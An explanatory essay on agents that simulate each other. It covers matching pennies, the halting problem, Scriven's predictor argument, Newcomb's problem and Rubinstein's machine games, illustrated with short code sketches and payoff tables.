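# Agents that simulate each other, and whether unlimited computation resolves the loop

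## How mutual simulation creates an infinite loop

In mutual simulation, each of two agents tries to predict the other by running the other's program, which in turn runs the first agent's program. The problem involves both game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. People do not face it literally, since nobody can run an exact copy of another person's mind. Software is easier to simulate. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe that anyone who has an AI agent's source code may be able to simulate it accurately. The familiar difficulty of players reasoning about each other's reasoning then becomes a question about what two programs do when they run.

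Take a game in which two players each show one side of a penny. The matcher wins if the sides agree, the mismatcher if they differ. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the text of the other as its input. An obvious plan for both is to run the other program, find out what it plays, and choose the winning reply:

```
def matcher(opponent):
    prediction = run(opponent, matcher)
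    return prediction

def mismatcher(opponent):
    prediction = run(opponent, mismatcher)
    return opposite(prediction)
```

Here `run(p, q)` executes program p with the text of program q as input, and `opposite` swaps heads and tails. The first few calls go as follows:

1. `matcher(mismatcher)` starts, and its first line calls `mismatcher(matcher)`.
2. `mismatcher(matcher)` starts, and its first line calls `matcher(mismatcher)`.
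3. `matcher(mismatcher)` starts again, with the same input as in step 1.

Neither program ever reaches its second line. Suppose the call in step 1 finished after n steps of computation. The call in step 3 is part of it, so that call would finish in fewer than n steps. But both calls run the same program on the same input, and a program without randomness then takes the same number of steps every time. So n would have to be smaller than itself, which is impossible. A real computer stops with a stack overflow, the error that occurs when unfinished calls have used up the memory, while an ideal computer with unlimited memory runs forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give this risk as their reason for studying programs that search for proofs about each other instead of running each other.

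### Holmes, Moriarty and the two games

In 1928, before computers existed, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-wrote the founding book of game theory with John von Neumann, illustrated this regress with a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes has boarded a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and sees his enemy Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. Each man can get off at Dover or at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty kills Holmes. If Holmes expects Moriarty at Dover, he chooses Canterbury. Moriarty can predict this, so he chooses Canterbury too. Holmes can predict that in turn, so he stays on the train to Dover, where Moriarty will be waiting if he reasons one step further.

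Apart from the trains, this is the penny game, which game theorists call matching pennies. Moriarty is the matcher and Holmes is the mismatcher. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and each cell lists the matcher's payoff first.

| Matching pennies | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
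| Matcher plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff (the average weighted by probability) against what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would have done better by switching.

An equilibrium does exist once players may use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If each player shows heads half the time, the other wins half the time whatever it does, so neither can gain by changing its strategy. No other mixture is an equilibrium. If the matcher showed heads more than half the time, the mismatcher would do best to always show tails, and the matcher would then do best to always show tails too.

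Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the chase uneven stakes. According to Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, they valued a killing at 100 for Moriarty, a partial escape at Canterbury at 0, and a clean escape through Dover at −50. Moriarty should then go to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4, which gives a 48% chance that they meet. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes is therefore as good as 48% dead when the train leaves. Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with its outcome, since Holmes either lives or dies. The difference matters a good deal when programs play the game, because a mixed strategy protects Holmes only while Moriarty cannot see the result of the draw. If the draw is itself a calculation inside Holmes's program, a perfect simulation reproduces it, and Moriarty learns which station Holmes will choose.

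The other game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. A player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is the best response to both cooperation (a payoff of 3 instead of 2) and defection (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

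Simulation can loop in this game as well. Suppose each program runs the other and then plays the best response. Defecting is the best response to any prediction, but neither program gets as far as defecting, because each is still simulating the other. A programmer could remove this loop by deleting the simulation, which isn't needed to choose a move. The prediction does matter for a program that runs its opponent and copies the result, which is meant to reward cooperation with cooperation. Kovarik and colleagues describe how two such programs simulate each other without end. Each would have copied the other correctly whether both cooperated or both defected. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, makes the same complaint about the rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates", which doesn't determine what either player does when both follow it.

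A fixed point is an assignment of predictions and actions that reproduces itself when every agent responds to it. If we count only definite actions, the two penny programs have no fixed point, two best responders in the prisoner's dilemma have one, and two copiers have two. All three pairs run forever, so the number of consistent answers doesn't determine whether the computation ends. A device that stopped the loop would still leave two consistent answers for the copiers and none for the penny programs.

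Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of artificial intelligence, described a more complicated version of the regress in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). An agent in the prisoner's dilemma that faces a good predictor should cooperate only if the other agent's cooperation depends on its own, and merely expecting cooperation is not enough. The other agent wants the same assurance, so the conditions nest without end. Yudkowsky noted that symmetry stops this regress, because two agents who reason alike about the same problem will reach the same conclusion, so each need only compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. He had no general method for many agents with unequal choices, and he posed finding one as an open problem.

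### Machines, halting and oracles

Proving what programs can predict requires an exact definition of "program". The usual one is the Turing machine, which Rubinstein describes as a device with an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite list. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. At each step it reads the symbol in front of it, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves along the tape, and which state comes next. It halts when it reaches a state marked as final, and the tape then holds its output. Some machines never halt. Church's thesis, which is widely accepted, holds that Turing machines can carry out any calculation that follows a definite procedure.

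A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. Given a description of a machine and an input, it produces whatever output that machine would produce. `run` above stands for this universal machine. Its weakness is that it runs forever, without warning, whenever the imitated machine does.

No general method can check in advance whether a simulation will end, because this is the halting problem, and no program can solve it for all programs. *Recursive Functions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the full proof, which is roughly as follows. If such a checker existed, we could use it to write a program g that takes a program's text, checks whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite: g loops if the checker reports halting, and halts if it reports looping. When g is given its own text, the checker's report is false either way,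 so the checker cannot exist. This construction, in which a machine consults a predictor about itself and then does the reverse, is called diagonalisation. The mismatcher in matching pennies does much the same when it predicts the matcher's choice and plays the other side of the coin.

A program can detect particular loops despite the halting problem. A slightly better matcher could detect in step 3 that it has returned to the call in step 1, and stop. But the simulation would have given it no prediction, and it would still have to choose which side of the penny to show.

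An oracle, in this theory, is an imagined device that answers every question of a certain kind in a single step, including questions that no program can answer. A halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program stops. Mathematicians use oracles to study what would still be impossible if a given limit on computation were removed.

A payoff table also has no entry for a player whose program never halts, and game theorists handle this case in different ways. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs and then acts, and leaves the outcome undefined if the programs do not halt. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all halt against one another, which excludes the penny programs before play begins. Rubinstein gives each player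 a default action, which counts as its move if its program never answers. If both defaults are heads, the matcher wins when the two penny programs run forever, although neither program has predicted anything.

### How two programs can read each other

So far each program has received its opponent's text from outside and passed its own text in the call to `run`. To do this, a program must have access to its own text. It can't store a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

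The way out is to store one piece of text and use it twice, as a command and as a quotation. Here is an example in English: Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Carrying out this instruction reproduces it in full. Programs that print their own text are called quines. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, known as his second recursion theorem. For every program R with two inputs, there is a program S that, given any x, does what R does when given x and the text of S. A programmer can therefore write a program that uses its own source code at any step.

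Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that quining can also give two programs access to each other's source. One way to do this is to write a single text containing both players' instructions and make each player that text plus a label, "play as matcher" or "play as mismatcher". Each player can then reconstruct the shared text by quining and read the other's instructions in it.

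*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines the outcome of a program game by giving each agent's source code to the other. Cooper and colleagues assume that every program also has its own source. Rubinstein constructs a machine that recognises itself without this assumption. Its first command writes the text of its remaining commands on the tape. Those commands compare the opponent's description with that text, check that the opponent's first command writes the same text, and print "cooperate" if both match and "defect" otherwise. Two of these machines cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and halt, because each compares texts and never runs the other. However, changing a single character in one of them leads to defection.

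### Why a simple opponent is enough

Prediction is often hard for reasons unrelated to loops. An opponent may be an enormous program that needs a week to choose a move, which a faster computer can deal with, or it may act on information that the predictor lacks and would have to obtain. If a chess program takes a billion steps but never simulates another agent, an observer with enough time can predict its move by running it to the end.

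The penny programs have two lines each, and both players know everything about them. The loop never ends because each program has to simulate the other before it can produce an output, and a faster computer or shorter code would not change that.

Simulation is only part of the problem. Fallenstein and colleagues consider two Turing machines that play matching pennies with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the state of the universe, including each other's code. Suppose each machine can correctly predict the other's move, by whatever method. Both machines are deterministic, so the matcher's move is either heads or tails. If it plays heads, the mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. The matcher predicts that and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. No consistent pair of moves exists, so two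 programs that try to compute one by simulating each other loop forever.

The economist Ken Binmore, whom Fallenstein and colleagues quote, argued that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly from their descriptions, but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to mapping the final route of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No amount of surveying can make the map correct, because the builders choose the route in response to it.

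### What "unbounded computation" can mean

Agents might not escape this infinite loop even with unlimited computing power. "Unlimited computing power" has at least three meanings, which differ in what they leave out.

In the weakest sense of unlimited computation, an agent may use any finite amount of time, but its computation has to end before it yields an answer. An ordinary Turing machine has this power, and with it the penny programs just nest more and more calls. Other programs might do better, and there are theorems on how well any machine can play against all possible opponents.

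In a stronger sense of unlimited computation, the agent has a halting oracle, or can complete infinitely many steps and then look at the result. Such an agent could establish that `matcher(mismatcher)` never returns. But a halting oracle is only guaranteed to work on ordinary programs, and the opponent may have an oracle too. AIXI, an ideal learning agent defined by Marcus Hutter, raises a similar difficulty. It weights all computable environments by simplicity and plans optimally against the mixture. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI is uncomputable, while the environments it considers are computable. It is therefore not obvious what AIXI should do when part of its environment is another AIXI.

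In the strongest sense of unlimited computation, the agent has an oracle that can also answer questions about machines that use the same oracle. Diagonalisation seems to rule this out, because a machine could ask the oracle for its own output and return the opposite. The reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by answering some questions at random.

Each of these powers raises the question of whether two agents that both have it can predict each other correctly and both play best responses. When several predictions are consistent, as with the two copiers in the prisoner's dilemma, another question is what would make both agents arrive at the same one.

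## What happens when one agent can compute more than the other

Philosophers discussed a version of mutual simulation in the 1960s while debating determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the past together fix everything that happens. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that even in a deterministic world, a predictor that knew every relevant fact could not predict some choices. His example is a person who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. Without hearing the prediction, this person can repeat the predictor's calculation and do the opposite, which is the mismatcher's plan in matching pennies.

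The argument has three premises about a chooser, C, and a predictor, P:

1. C chooses rationally between two or more options and is physically able to take any of them.
2. C cares more about falsifying P's prediction than about which option to take.
3. C knows what information P has, and can work out everything it implies about the choice before having to choose.

Suppose P's information is true and implies that C will show heads. By the third premise, C can derive the same prediction. By the other two, C then shows tails. This contradicts the prediction, so P's information must either contain an error or imply nothing about what C will do.

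C could also defend itself by choosing at random, but Scriven showed that duplicating P's calculation works better. A random choice among n options still matches P's guess one time in n. In matching pennies, a successful duplicator always wins, for a payoff of 1, while a randomiser averages 0.5. The duplicator's advantage shrinks as the number of options grows.

P gains nothing by keeping the prediction secret, since C never relied on hearing it. Anticipating the trick and reversing its first answer doesn't help P either. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reject Scriven's conclusion but defend him on this point: however many times P reverses its answer, C duplicates the whole process and defies the final answer.

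A third person watching P and C can sometimes predict C better than P does, by predicting the opposite of whatever P predicts. This works only if C does not also want to defy the third person, or does not know what that person knows. Scriven added that if C has n options, it can defeat at most n − 1 predictors. A penny gives C two options, so C can defy P or the third person, but not both if they disagree.

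Scriven compared his result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that certain formal systems always leave some formula unprovable, however much we strengthen them. Similarly, P can learn more about C and make new predictions, but once C has the same information, C again has a choice that P cannot predict. He thought a computer could play C's part as well as a person could, since it is simple to program a computer to defy a prediction.

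### Why both sides cannot have enough time

Lewis and Richardson, who call the two sides the predictor and the avoider, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes both can have enough time to calculate. The predictor needs enough time to finish, because running out of time would show only that this predictor was too slow, not that the choice is unpredictable in principle. The avoider needs enough time to duplicate the predictor's work. But the time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does, and there may be no pair of time limits that gives both enough.

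For example, suppose the matcher is the predictor, the mismatcher is the avoider, and simulating one step of another program takes two steps. Each player has a fixed budget of steps and shows heads if the budget runs out before its simulation ends.

| Matcher's budget | Mismatcher's budget | Course of the game | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 steps | 1,000 steps | The mismatcher runs out of time and shows heads. The matcher simulates all 1,000 of its steps and shows heads. | Matcher |
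| 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps | The matcher runs out of time and shows heads. The mismatcher simulates all 1,000 of its steps and shows tails. | Mismatcher |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | Both run out of time and show heads. | Matcher, because of the defaults |

A small advantage is not enough to finish the simulation. A matcher with 1,500 steps could not predict a mismatcher that uses 1,000, because simulating those 1,000 steps would take 2,000. The matcher would win only because of the defaults.

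No other budgets would let both finish. Let p be the number of steps the predictor takes and a the number the avoider takes. If the predictor simulates the avoider to the end, p is at least 2a. If the avoider simulates the predictor to the end, a is at least 2p. Then p is at least 4p, which is impossible when p is positive. A similar contradiction arises whenever simulating n steps takes more than n steps, because each player would need a bigger budget than the other.

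A player might find a shortcut and predict the other without running every step. This can change who wins, but it can't make both succeed. If the predictor reached a correct answer and the avoider found it out in time, by whatever methods, the avoider would make it incorrect. Lewis and Richardson therefore take Scriven's proof, which he used to show that a choice can be unpredictable, as a convincing reason to deny that both sides can have enough time.

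They suspect that ordinary language hid the problem. For any given avoider, some possible predictor has enough time, and for any given predictor, some possible avoider does. This is easily summed up as "both can do enough calculation" and then misread as saying that both can do enough against each other, which does not follow. Scriven can prove that every predictor has some avoider it cannot predict, but he wanted a single avoider that no predictor could predict.

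Removing the avoider's limit and letting it postpone its choice until it has finished calculating could rescue that stronger claim, because no predictor with a finite budget could then predict it. But a predictor could be unlimited too, and when two unlimited players meet, neither ever stops, just as the two penny programs call each other forever. Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider's limit could be as high as we like, but not infinite, because they do not think endless calculation is possible even in principle.

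### Devices that defy a revealed prediction

Extra speed doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its prediction to the agent it is predicting. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) considers a box with a red and a green light. The box receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other. Such a counterpredictive device is easy to build and needs almost no computing power. A predictor a billion times faster than the box still fails, because the box waits for the announcement before it acts.

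Ismael's explanation is that the prediction interferes with the event it is about. To predict which light will come on, the predictor needs to know the box's input, which is the answer it is still working out. She gives a simpler case, in which someone asks a predictor whether the answer it is about to display is "no". It can't answer correctly, because both "yes" and "no" would be false. If the question is whether the answer will be "yes", either reply would be true. The first question has no fixed point, like the penny players, and the second has two, like the copiers in the prisoner's dilemma.

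She also argues from physics that a predictor inside the universe can never know the universe's total state, because some of the influences on a future event have not yet reached the predictor. This argument matters for the debate about determinism but not for program games, where each player can read everything that determines the other's move and interference is the only obstacle to prediction.

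Other philosophers explain the problem differently. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a dispute between Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers on one side and Victor Gijsbers on the other. Rummens and Cuypers hold that the problem arises only for an embedded predictor, one that is part of the world it predicts. An external predictor would add no event to the world by making its prediction, so it could foresee that the embedded predictor will announce "red" and that the box will therefore turn green.

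Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that an external predictor could succeed, but objects that this doesn't explain why the embedded predictor fails. He defends an explanation that Ismael proposed in 2016 and later abandoned, in which the laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens, including the future. A predictor that will face a working counterpredictive device therefore cannot yet know all the laws. This explanation would be hard to apply to programs, because their rules are written down before play begins.

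Gijsbers argues that a predictor can fail even if it is outside the world. If the external predictor follows an algorithm that a machine inside the world can also run, the machine can use it to predict its own next action and then do the opposite. The external predictor then either gets the machine wrong or never reaches an answer, even though the two have had no contact. Gijsbers argues that this repeats Turing's proof about the halting problem, and that the whole paradox depends on it. According to Takács, Rummens replied that the example is artificial and has no bearing on human agents.

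Takács sides with Gijsbers but overstates the result as a proof that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. Turing's proof shows only that no single method works for every program. Many programs, such as one that prints "heads" and stops, are easy to predict.

Gijsbers and Ismael disagree most sharply. Ismael holds that solving the halting problem would change nothing. I think both are right, but about different machines.

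The box with two lights only reverses its input, which is easy to compute, and even a predictor with a halting oracle would fail against it. Gijsbers's machine, however, has to run the predictor's method itself. If an external predictor used a halting oracle and no machine inside the world had one, the machine could not copy that method, and the argument would no longer show that the predictor fails. The predictor would have an advantage similar to that of a matcher with a budget of 3,000 steps over a mismatcher with 1,000.

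### Newcomb's problem

In matching pennies, whichever player can compute enough to simulate the other wins. In Newcomb's problem, however, extra computing power can do harm. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A very reliable predictor has already filled the boxes, and it put the million in box B only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

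| Newcomb's problem | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People disagree about whether to take one box or both. Two-boxers point out that the money is already in place, and that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor predicted. One-boxers point out that agents who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while agents who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxers receive $1,000,000 × q on average, and two-boxers receive $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − q). One-boxers therefore do better on average when q is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

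When the agent is a program, the predictor can run it, provided the predictor has more computing power than the agent. The same program then produces both the prediction and the choice. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes an agent that looks for proofs about what each of its possible outputs would lead to. It can easily prove that taking both boxes implies a payoff of $1,000 and that taking one implies $1,000,000, so it takes one.

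### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Gary Drescher, who has written on decision theory, reversed the difference in computing power. In his version, the agent can simulate the predictor in full, but the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute. The problem is called "agent simulates predictor", after a 2011 post listed on the *Agent Simulates Predictor* page of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

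Suppose the strong agent uses this program:

```
def strong_agent(predictor):
    box_b = run(predictor, strong_agent)
    if box_b + 1000 > box_b:
        return "both boxes"
    return "one box"
```

Here `run` returns the amount that the predictor puts in box B. The simulation ends because the predictor never runs the agent. Once the agent has the result, it treats the contents of box B as fixed. Whether box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, so the agent takes both.

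The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, by reading the agent's program and noticing that the comparison in the third line is true for every amount. So it leaves box B empty, the agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the predictor could reason as in the ordinary problem, take one box and get $1,000,000.

Here the weaker side uses a shortcut to predict the stronger one. The step-count argument does not rule this out, because the agent is not trying to defy the prediction. Both sides finish their calculations, and both are right. The problem is that the agent would take both boxes whatever the prediction, so "both boxes" is the only prediction that can come true.

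More computing power lowers the agent's payoff because of how the agent uses it. The agent learns a fact about box B from the simulation, then picks the best action given that fact. But the predictor decided what to put in the box based on how the agent would respond to such facts. An equally powerful agent that ran the simulation but ignored the result would get the million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the same problem, shows that power can also differ in kind.

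The post describes a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, which can prove that the first side's reasoning is sound. The post works through two cases for an agent that decides by searching for proofs. In the first, the agent takes one box for the right reasons, and in the second it takes both boxes, much as Drescher's agent does. So knowing which side can compute more is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

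### Choosing a policy before computing the prediction

One response is to have the agent choose a policy, meaning a rule for what to do given each possible result of the simulation, before it learns the result. There are four such rules in Drescher's problem:

| Agent's rule | Predictions that would come true | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the simulation shows | One box | $1,000,000 |
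| Take both boxes whatever the simulation shows | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor expects | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite of what the predictor expects | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that can simulate the predictor can follow one of four rules. If the predictor can tell which rule the agent follows, always taking one box guarantees the million. Always taking both boxes is what the strong agent does when it decides after the simulation. If the agent does whatever was predicted, either prediction would be correct, so the payoff depends on which one the predictor settles on. If the agent does the opposite of what was predicted, neither prediction can be correct, as with the chooser Scriven described.

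The idea comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced what is now called updateless decision theory. Dai's agent knows its own program, and when it receives an input, it works out what would happen if the program responded with each possible output. It counts the consequences everywhere something runs or predicts the program, including in situations that the input has already ruled out.

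Dai illustrates this with a coin toss. An agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, a predictor asks the agent to hand over the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. Dai's agent pays because it ranks its possible outputs by their value across both outcomes of the toss.

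Drescher meant his problem as a challenge to this theory. Dai's agent does not discard possibilities because of what it observes, but it can deduce the contents of box B. Once it deduces that the box is empty, it no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice, so it takes both boxes like any other strong agent. To get the million, it must also avoid acting on some of its own deductions.

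In the discussion under the post, Dai considered doing this by having the agent return whatever its creator would write, given unlimited time, in a table of the best output for every possible input. In Drescher's problem, the creator could run the predictor on each candidate table, see that a table that one-boxes leads to a full box, and choose that one. The creator can do this without confusion because the prediction still depends on which table the creator picks.

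This works less well if the predictor acted before the creator did. A creator who reasons about what each choice would cause would treat the box's contents as already fixed, and would write a table that takes both boxes. Yudkowsky gave a similar example in the same discussion, of an agent that reasons causally and rewrites itself at 7 a.m. It will arrange to take one box against predictors that inspect its program after 7 a.m., but not against one that inspected it at 6:59. He thought it made little sense to treat the two so differently.

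An agent without such a creator has to choose the policy itself, and it is unclear how much it should compute first. It must think enough about the predictor to see that one-boxing earns more, but stop before it treats the prediction as settled. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that would supply suitable probabilities for facts the agent had not yet worked out, and called how to build one an open problem.

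The predictor also has to be able to see the agent's policy. Suppose it considers only computing power and leaves box B empty for every agent strong enough to simulate it. A strong agent that commits to taking only box B then gets nothing, and would have done better to take both boxes.

Some philosophers reject the policy view even where following it earns more. Schwarz discusses a version with transparent boxes, which is close to the position of an agent that has simulated the predictor. He argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, though he grants that nearly all the agents who irrationally take one box end up with a million. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge a single act, given what the agent knows, or the pattern of behaviour that led the predictor to fill the box. On either view, someone designing an agent before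 the predictor inspects it should expect a higher payoff from an agent that takes one box.

Choosing a policy first helps less when the other agent is an opponent. In matching pennies, a mismatcher that commits to heads loses to any matcher that can read the commitment. Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the prisoner's dilemma. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI to play it once, with the source code hidden. He expected both to build defectors, since neither designer's choice affects the other's. Yudkowsky answered that his own symmetry argument applies to the designers too, so their choices are not independent.

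### When agent and predictor simulate each other

Drescher's predictor avoids a loop because it never runs the agent. *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) considers the case where both sides predict equally well and each waits for the other. An agent called Marion follows the fourth rule in the table above, taking both boxes if she predicts that box B is full and only box B if she predicts that it is empty. If the predictor expects her to take one box, it fills box B, so she takes both. If it expects her to take both, it leaves box B empty, so she takes one. No prediction is correct, and the two simulations never end.

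Slimepriestess adds a fallback clause under which Marion takes only box B if the reasoning would never halt. The predictor can foresee this and fill the box, so Marion gets $1,000,000. One commenter on the post objected that an agent who can defeat the predictor is no longer facing Newcomb's problem, which assumes a reliable predictor. Another objected that, because of the halting problem, Marion cannot always tell an endless loop from a very long calculation and would have to use a time limit instead. A third suggested, tentatively, that if both sides searched for proofs about each other, neither would find one, so the predictor would leave box B empty and Marion would take only box B and get nothing.

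With time limits, the result again depends on who can compute more. Suppose that when time runs out, Marion takes only box B and the predictor leaves box B empty. If the predictor has a large enough advantage, it simulates Marion until she gives up, sees her take one box, and fills box B, so she gets $1,000,000. If their budgets are equal, both give up and she gets nothing. If Marion has a large enough advantage, she simulates the predictor until it gives up, learns that box B is empty, and follows her rule by taking only that box, so she gets nothing. If the predictor instead filled box B by default, she would get $1,001,000 with the same advantage.

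## Why no Turing machine plays well against every opponent

When both players have a fixed limit on computation steps, the one that can simulate the other wins. Now suppose instead that each player is a Turing machine that reads a description of the other and may compute for any finite number of steps before it acts.

*Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1988), the second part of a paper Ken Binmore began in 1987, explored what it takes to model rational players as computing machines. Binmore suggested imagining such players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a program's entire text. Rubinstein later collected the main results in a short chapter and credited many of the ideas to Binmore and to Luca Anderlini, who published on the subject in 1990.

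Treating players as programs also solves a problem about what a player can be. A player that knows its opponent's type could, in principle, respond to each type in any way. No collection of types can include every way of responding to its own members, because with n types and two actions there are 2ⁿ ways to assign an action to every type, which is more than n, and the same is true of infinite collections. Programs avoid this problem because each one is a finite text, so we can list them all, but many ways of responding have no program.

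### Running an opponent that has no time limit

Rubinstein's machines receive only the opponent's description, but a machine can recognise its own description, so it can search the list of all machines until it finds itself, then use the universal machine to run the opponent on that description. This machine, the `matcher` from matching pennies, halts exactly when its opponent does and gives the same output. It therefore correctly predicts every opponent that halts against it, however long the opponent takes.

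A machine can also run its opponent in this way and then change the output, as the `mismatcher` does. Any machine that halts with a prediction of the mismatcher's move is wrong. Scriven wanted a single avoider that no predictor could predict, and without time limits the mismatcher is one. However, it halts only if its opponent does, and it runs forever against the matcher.

The matcher can't avoid this by first checking whether its opponent will halt. Suppose a machine K could determine, for every opponent, whether that opponent halts when it reads K. We could then build an opponent that reads K, computes what K reports about it, and does the opposite, which would make K's report false.

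### Default actions

A machine may therefore run forever, or it may stop with an output that doesn't name a move. In both cases Rubinstein counts the player's default action as its move. He admits that this is arbitrary. He also thinks the need for defaults shows that the standard model of a game omits details that matter once the players' deliberation is part of the analysis.

The choice of defaults matters a great deal. If the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a machine whose action is a best response to the action of every possible opponent. The machine works like this:

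```
def responder(opponent):
    move = run(opponent, responder)
    if move in opponent_actions:
        return best_response(move)
    return my_default
```

To prove that it always best responds, we only need to check three cases:

1. The opponent halts with a proper move. The responder then looks up the best response in the payoff table and plays it.
2. The opponent halts with a meaningless output. The opponent's default then counts as its move, and the responder plays its own default, which is a best response because the defaults form an equilibrium.
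3. The opponent never halts. The responder never halts either, so both defaults count, and again the responder's default is a best response.

In case 3 the responder never finds out what its opponent does. It plays well only because the default move set by the rules is the right one. When two responders meet, neither halts, so both play their default moves. If a game has several equilibria, whoever sets the defaults chooses among them.

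The proof for one player needs only that player's default to be a best response to the other's, which is half of the assumption. In matching pennies, no pair of defaults is an equilibrium, but one player's default is always a best response to the other's. The matcher's program wins against every possible opponent program if the defaults are the same, and the mismatcher's program does if they differ.

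Koppl and Rosser (2002) returned to Holmes and Moriarty in *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind*. Suppose each man is a machine, and a man who never reaches a decision stays on his train to Dover. Then a Moriarty who simulates Holmes always catches him. If Moriarty's train instead stopped at Canterbury unless he ordered otherwise, a Holmes who simulates Moriarty would always escape. The stakes and the two men's reasoning are the same in both versions.

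Another remedy is to admit only programs that always stop. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered programs that simulate an opponent for some number of steps N, copy its move if it has halted by then, and defect otherwise. For any program, another with a larger N could forecast its moves, so there would be "no godlike program superior to all others".

### A game in which every machine fails

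In Rubinstein's example of a game without a perfect responder, player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two. Player 1's payoff comes first, and both players' default is b.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays c | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The game looks easy because player 2 does better with a than with b whatever player 1 does, and if both play a, each gets the highest payoff in the table. Player 1's best response to a is a, and its best response to b is c. Both players default to b, which is not an equilibrium because player 1 gets 0 and could get 2 by playing c.

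No machine for player 1 best responds to every opponent, because every machine fails against this one:

```
def spoiler(candidate):
    move = run(candidate, spoiler)
    if move == "a":
        return "b"
    return "a"
```

| What the candidate does | What the spoiler does | Candidate's payoff | Payoff from a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts with a | Plays b | 1 | 2, from c |
| Halts with b, or with a meaningless output | Plays a | 1 | 3, from a |
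| Halts with c | Plays a | 0 | 3, from a |
| Never halts | Never halts, so b counts | 0 | 2, from c |

The same spoiler program defeats every candidate. Randomising would not help player 1 either. If its machine could output a mixed strategy, the spoiler could play b against a machine certain to play a, and a against any other mixture. Either way, player 1 would have done better with another strategy.

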